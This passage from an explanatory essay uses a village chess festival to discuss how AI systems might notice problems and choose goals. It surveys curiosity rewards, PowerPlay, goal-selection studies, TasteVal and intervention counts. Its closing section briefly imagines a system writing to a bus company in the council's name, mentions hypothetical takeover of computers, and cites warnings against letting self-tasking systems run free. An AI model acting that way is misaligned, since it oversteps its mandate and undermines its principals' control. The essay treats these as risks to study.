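The bundle can test the program on Friday's data, giving the program only what the organisers knew at noon and comparing its warnings with the list of twenty players who missed the bus. A program that warned all sixty players would catch all twenty, so the test must also count the forty false alarms. The bundle may make its own test too easy. Saturday evening will provide a better test, because the bundle doesn't control who gets home.

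Storing the finished program is easy, but a fixed router runs a tool only when a request matches it, and nobody will ask at noon whether they are going to miss a bus at half past six. The program needs a standing instruction to run every day, which a fixed router cannot give. The router therefore can't detect the problem or use the program that solves it.

### Whether the part that notices must be general

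The alarm that counts requests contains no information about chess or buses. Researchers have tried to build curiosity from similarly narrow signals, such as prediction error. A system predicts what will happen next and treats a large error as a sign that there is something to learn.

Rewarding error goes wrong when the errors come from pure chance. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) describe the standard example, an agent that stares at television static because it can never predict the next picture. They solve this by rewarding improvement instead. In these invented figures, the festival bundle makes two kinds of prediction and records how often it is wrong.

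| Prediction | Friday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who will win the toss for the white pieces | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Whether a game will run past half past six | 40% | 25% | 15% |

A system that studied whatever it predicted worst would keep studying coin tosses, which it can't learn to predict. If it instead studied things it was getting better at predicting, it would study the length of games and move on once it stopped improving.

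Hou and colleagues use two neural networks, one to predict what the agent will see and the other to predict how wrong the first network would have been before its latest update. The reward is

log(expected earlier error) − log(current error).

The reward uses logarithms, so a fall from 40% to 20% counts as much as a fall from 20% to 10%. In experiments, agents with this reward explored more of a three-dimensional maze and scored higher in Atari games than agents with earlier kinds of curiosity.

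A narrow signal can therefore show that something is worth learning, but only if it concerns something the system already predicts. The festival bundle never predicted whether players would get home, so it had no error to detect. A system with a broad model of village life might have predicted an empty hall at eight o'clock and registered an error when twenty people were there. The signal can be simple if the model behind it is broad. To foresee the problem weeks in advance, the system would also have to use that model to simulate the evening.

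### Rules for inventing goals

#### PowerPlay

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposed a program that invents its own problems. It searches for a new task and a change to its problem solver at the same time, and accepts the first pair that meets three conditions:

1. The old solver cannot do the new task.
2. The changed solver can.
3. The changed solver can still do every earlier task.

The new task may also be to do an old one faster or with less memory. Searching for both a task and its solution need not be harder than searching for a solution alone, because the program can choose a task that is easy to solve. Checking the third condition may take most of the work. After 1,000 tasks, every change could require 1,000 checks. If the program records which parts of the solver each task uses, then after changing a part that only ten tasks use, it needs to recheck only those ten.

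The program could exploit a loophole in this rule by giving each new task its own unused part of the solver, which would leave the old tasks undisturbed. The solver would then become a collection of separate tools, one for each task. Schmidhuber expects limited storage to force the program to reuse its parts eventually, and thinks reuse will often start sooner because tasks that need only a little new code are easier to find.

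Schmidhuber also accepts that the rule is greedy. Because the program always takes the easiest new task, it may put off a hard one that would have been far more valuable. Its skills are also not guaranteed to help with problems people care about, and could even slow it down. Schmidhuber suggests adding some outside tasks to steer it, which means people again choose part of what it learns.

#### Choosing goals by progress

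Other systems choose which goals to practise by how fast they are improving at each one. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (2017) describes a humanoid robot that was given no particular target. By following its own progress, it worked up from simple skills to nested tool use, in which one tool operates another.

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, applied the idea to a small language model in a text game about growing plants and animals. The model practises each goal in proportion to

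|success rate now − success rate some time ago|.

Suppose the model's success at growing plants rises from 30% to 50%, while its success at growing plant-eating animals falls from 20% to 10%. It will practise growing plants twice as often as growing animals. It still practises growing animals because forgetting also counts as change. Apart from some random exploration, it doesn't practise goals that it has mastered or always fails.

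The experiment had 25,000 goals, and 80% were impossible, such as growing a lion in a scene without the water that plants need. Only about 25 involved growing carnivores. Testing the model on every goal would have taken too long, so a second copy of the model learned to estimate success from the wording of each goal. Progress on one goal then changed the estimates for similar ones. After 500,000 attempts, the model succeeded at least 90% of the time in every category. No other method did this unless experts had sorted the goals into groups beforehand.

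The method works poorly when the model is making no progress on anything. All goals then look equally unpromising, so it has to choose at random, and it picks a carnivore goal only about once in a thousand tries. The score also ignores importance, so a festival bundle that followed it might spend the weekend learning an unimportant skill such as juggling.

Most such systems measure how well an agent does at a goal immediately. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) suggests measuring instead how well it does after briefly adapting to the goal. That would tie the choice of goals more closely to the second meaning of "general", the ability to learn.

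#### Open-endedness

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system that keeps inventing "open-ended". A system is open-ended to an observer if its products are both novel and learnable. They are novel if there is always a later product that is harder to predict, and learnable if seeing more of the past products makes later ones easier to predict.

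The invented figures below show how wrong an engineer might be when predicting the designs of a system that invents aircraft.

| Designs seen so far | Error on design 30 | Error on design 40 | Error on design 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 20 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The errors grow from left to right, which shows that the designs are novel, and shrink from top to bottom, which shows that they are learnable. A mouse would learn nothing from the same designs, and an alien expert might find nothing new in them, so the system would not be open-ended to either of them.

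Random static fails the definition because an observer soon learns that it is random and then has nothing more to discover. AlphaGo passes, though only within Go, because it kept finding strategies that surprised human experts and that they could learn from. An agent called AdA, which practised on a pool of 25 billion possible tasks in a simulated world, passed for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off.

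In 2024, Hughes and colleagues classed foundation models as general but not open-ended, because a model trained on a fixed collection of data would eventually stop surprising anyone who knew that collection well. They allowed for an exception if a model recombined ideas and something outside it checked the results. OpenAI's mathematical discoveries of 2026 fit that exception. They were new to mathematicians, who also learned from them, as Pass did in turning a proof into an explicit algorithm.

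People had chosen the mathematical problems, however, just as they had chosen Go for AlphaGo. Open-endedness therefore describes what a system produces, regardless of who set its aims, and it doesn't guarantee that the output is useful. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system could end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins, and they consider guiding such a system an unsolved problem.

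### How well AI chooses

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of 175 people and five language models in a game about brewing potions. Each of six potions had a secret recipe of two or four ingredients in a fixed order. Players chose which potion to try to brew before each of 144 attempts, then took a surprise test on all six. People earned nothing extra for doing well on the test.

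People got 40% right in their free attempts and 64% right in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B scored higher than people in the free attempts, but their scores fell sharply in the test because they had found a recipe that worked and kept repeating it. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored more widely and got almost everything right in the test. A festival bundle that repeated what worked, as GPT-5 did, would keep producing perfect pairings without ever addressing the buses.

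The five models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so these results may not hold for the best models now. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their success in the free attempts but barely changed GPT-5's choice of goals. Testing the newer GPT-5.4 on the version made for people did not change the conclusions.

#### Choosing experiments

Choosing an experiment requires a more demanding kind of judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgement separately from the ability to write code. The model under test described experiments in words, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. The eight tasks were AI research problems, such as selecting training data, and each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the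 best human attempt at each task set the standard.

The main measure is

computing the expert needed ÷ computing the model needed

to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the result is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Among leading models, this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing, has shown no such acceleration.

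Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by originality. Some only tuned a known method, others combined several known methods, and a few changed part of one. None contained a part that was new to the research literature. Neither did the human experts' submissions, of which 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined several and 8% changed part of one. So the lack of inventions doesn't distinguish the models from people, at least on tasks of this size.

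On four tasks, the researchers hid the scoring method, so the models had to judge their own work. The models built their own tests in almost every run, but Claude Opus 5.0's result fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts had done only the easier version, with the scoring method visible. Still, the drop suggests that models can work without an outside judge but do much worse. Claude Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated a run, whereas the best human experts began by measuring how much identical runs differed and later ignored any improvement smaller than that.

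In another test, models read descriptions of completed experiments and predicted the experiments' scores without seeing the results. This skill would help a system judge whether a tool is worth making. The models' accuracy was about halfway between that of repeating the previous score and the best that random variation allows.

All this begins after someone has chosen the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn count choosing problems as part of research taste, but TasteVal doesn't test that part.

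#### An enzyme system and a dispute

A discovery in biology came closer to the step of noticing. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that about 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system in viruses. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. When Hunt wrote in early October, nobody knew what the system did. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), Anthropic said Claude had worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

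Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. The team had studied the enzymes for four years. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had given the search more guidance than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied, in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that Claude does not train on users' conversations and that the company's biologists cannot read them.

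"High-level direction" could mean a broad request or a narrow one. If the scientists asked for anything unusual in viral DNA, the agents were mostly responsible for noticing the pattern. If they asked for enzymes of this type next to repeated sequences, the scientists had already decided what would count as a discovery. The exact instructions and a record of who first picked out the pattern from the other results would help to show which happened.

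#### Faster research at Anthropic

The independent evaluator METR examined AI's effect on a whole company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

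That is a large effect, but it could occur even if people still chose every research question, as long as AI answered them faster. Well-specified tasks also leave out the work of deciding what to specify. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell how people and AI divided the work.

### Counting human interventions

If people do most of the choosing, we can measure a system's narrowness by counting how often they have to step in. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, calls a system narrow if a person has to change it whenever its environment changes in a way that matters. By this definition, even a very capable language model is narrow if someone has to rewrite its prompt or retrain it for each new job.

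Kriuk's score for adaptivity is

(1 − *h*/*h*ₘₐₓ) × *ρ*,

where *h* is the number of settings that people must choose for each task, *h*ₘₐₓ is the number for a specialist tuned by hand, and *ρ* is the system's performance as a share of the specialist's. If the specialist needs 50 settings, and another system needs 10 and does 90% as well, the other system scores (1 − 10/50) × 0.9 = 0.72. The specialist itself scores zero, however good it is.

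This captures a difference that a list of skills misses. A system that added the pairing and bus programs by itself, even if it ended up with no more skills than the festival bundle, would score higher than the bundle, which needs a person to add them.

Counting interventions treats them all alike, though. Choosing the size of a network and realising that players will be stranded would each count as one, although the second is much harder to replace. Some interventions also happen because people want to stay in control. If the council insists on approving every new program, we can't tell from that whether the system needed its approval.

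### Whether generality requires goals

Kriuk distinguishes adaptive systems, which adjust to a task, from general ones, which also form their own goals. Others disagree about whether generality is related to goals.

Ruthenis argues in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* that every step of general reasoning is a step towards some outcome. A planner needs something to plan for, and someone searching their memory for useful facts needs a use for them. On this view, general intelligence works like a function that takes an objective as its input. But any objective will do, and it can change from moment to moment, so the argument doesn't show that a general mind must have a lasting goal.

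Drexler treats agency as optional, since his services can be extremely capable while each performs a limited task that someone has set. That is compatible with Ruthenis's argument, because the objective can come from the task. Others think generality and goal-directedness are independent. Image classifiers, for example, have become more accurate and more general without developing plans to take over other computers to speed up their training. A common reply is that even if a general learning method has no goals, someone will build an agent with it because agents are profitable.

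The writer Gwern Branwen gave the best-known version of this reply in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool AI only gives answers for people to act on, whereas an agent can act without waiting for a person and choose what data to collect, which calculations to run and what to try next. An agent should therefore learn more from the same resources, so competition favours agents. TasteVal supports the claim about learning, because models that chose better experiments reached the same results with less computing, although they were all working towards a score that someone else had set.

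Choosing subgoals is therefore different from having aims of one's own. If the council asks a system to run the festival and it decides to write a bus program, it has chosen a subgoal, but the aim still comes from the council. Deciding which tool to make requires only the ability to choose subgoals. PowerPlay goes further by inventing its own tasks, but it follows a rule that Schmidhuber chose. People are in a somewhat similar position if, as Chiappe and MacDonald propose, evolution gave them needs such as hunger and they use their general abilities to find new ways to meet those needs.

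Systems that only choose subgoals can still cause trouble. One whose goal was to get every player home might write to the bus company in the council's name and demand a later bus. Schmidhuber advises against letting a general version of PowerPlay run freely on the internet, because the tasks it invents could conflict with what people want.

One way to look for a system's own aims is to withdraw the aim it was given. If the council cancels the festival, a system that chose only subgoals has no reason to keep tracking the buses. One that keeps tracking them might have acquired an aim of its own, or it might be following its original instructions too rigidly.
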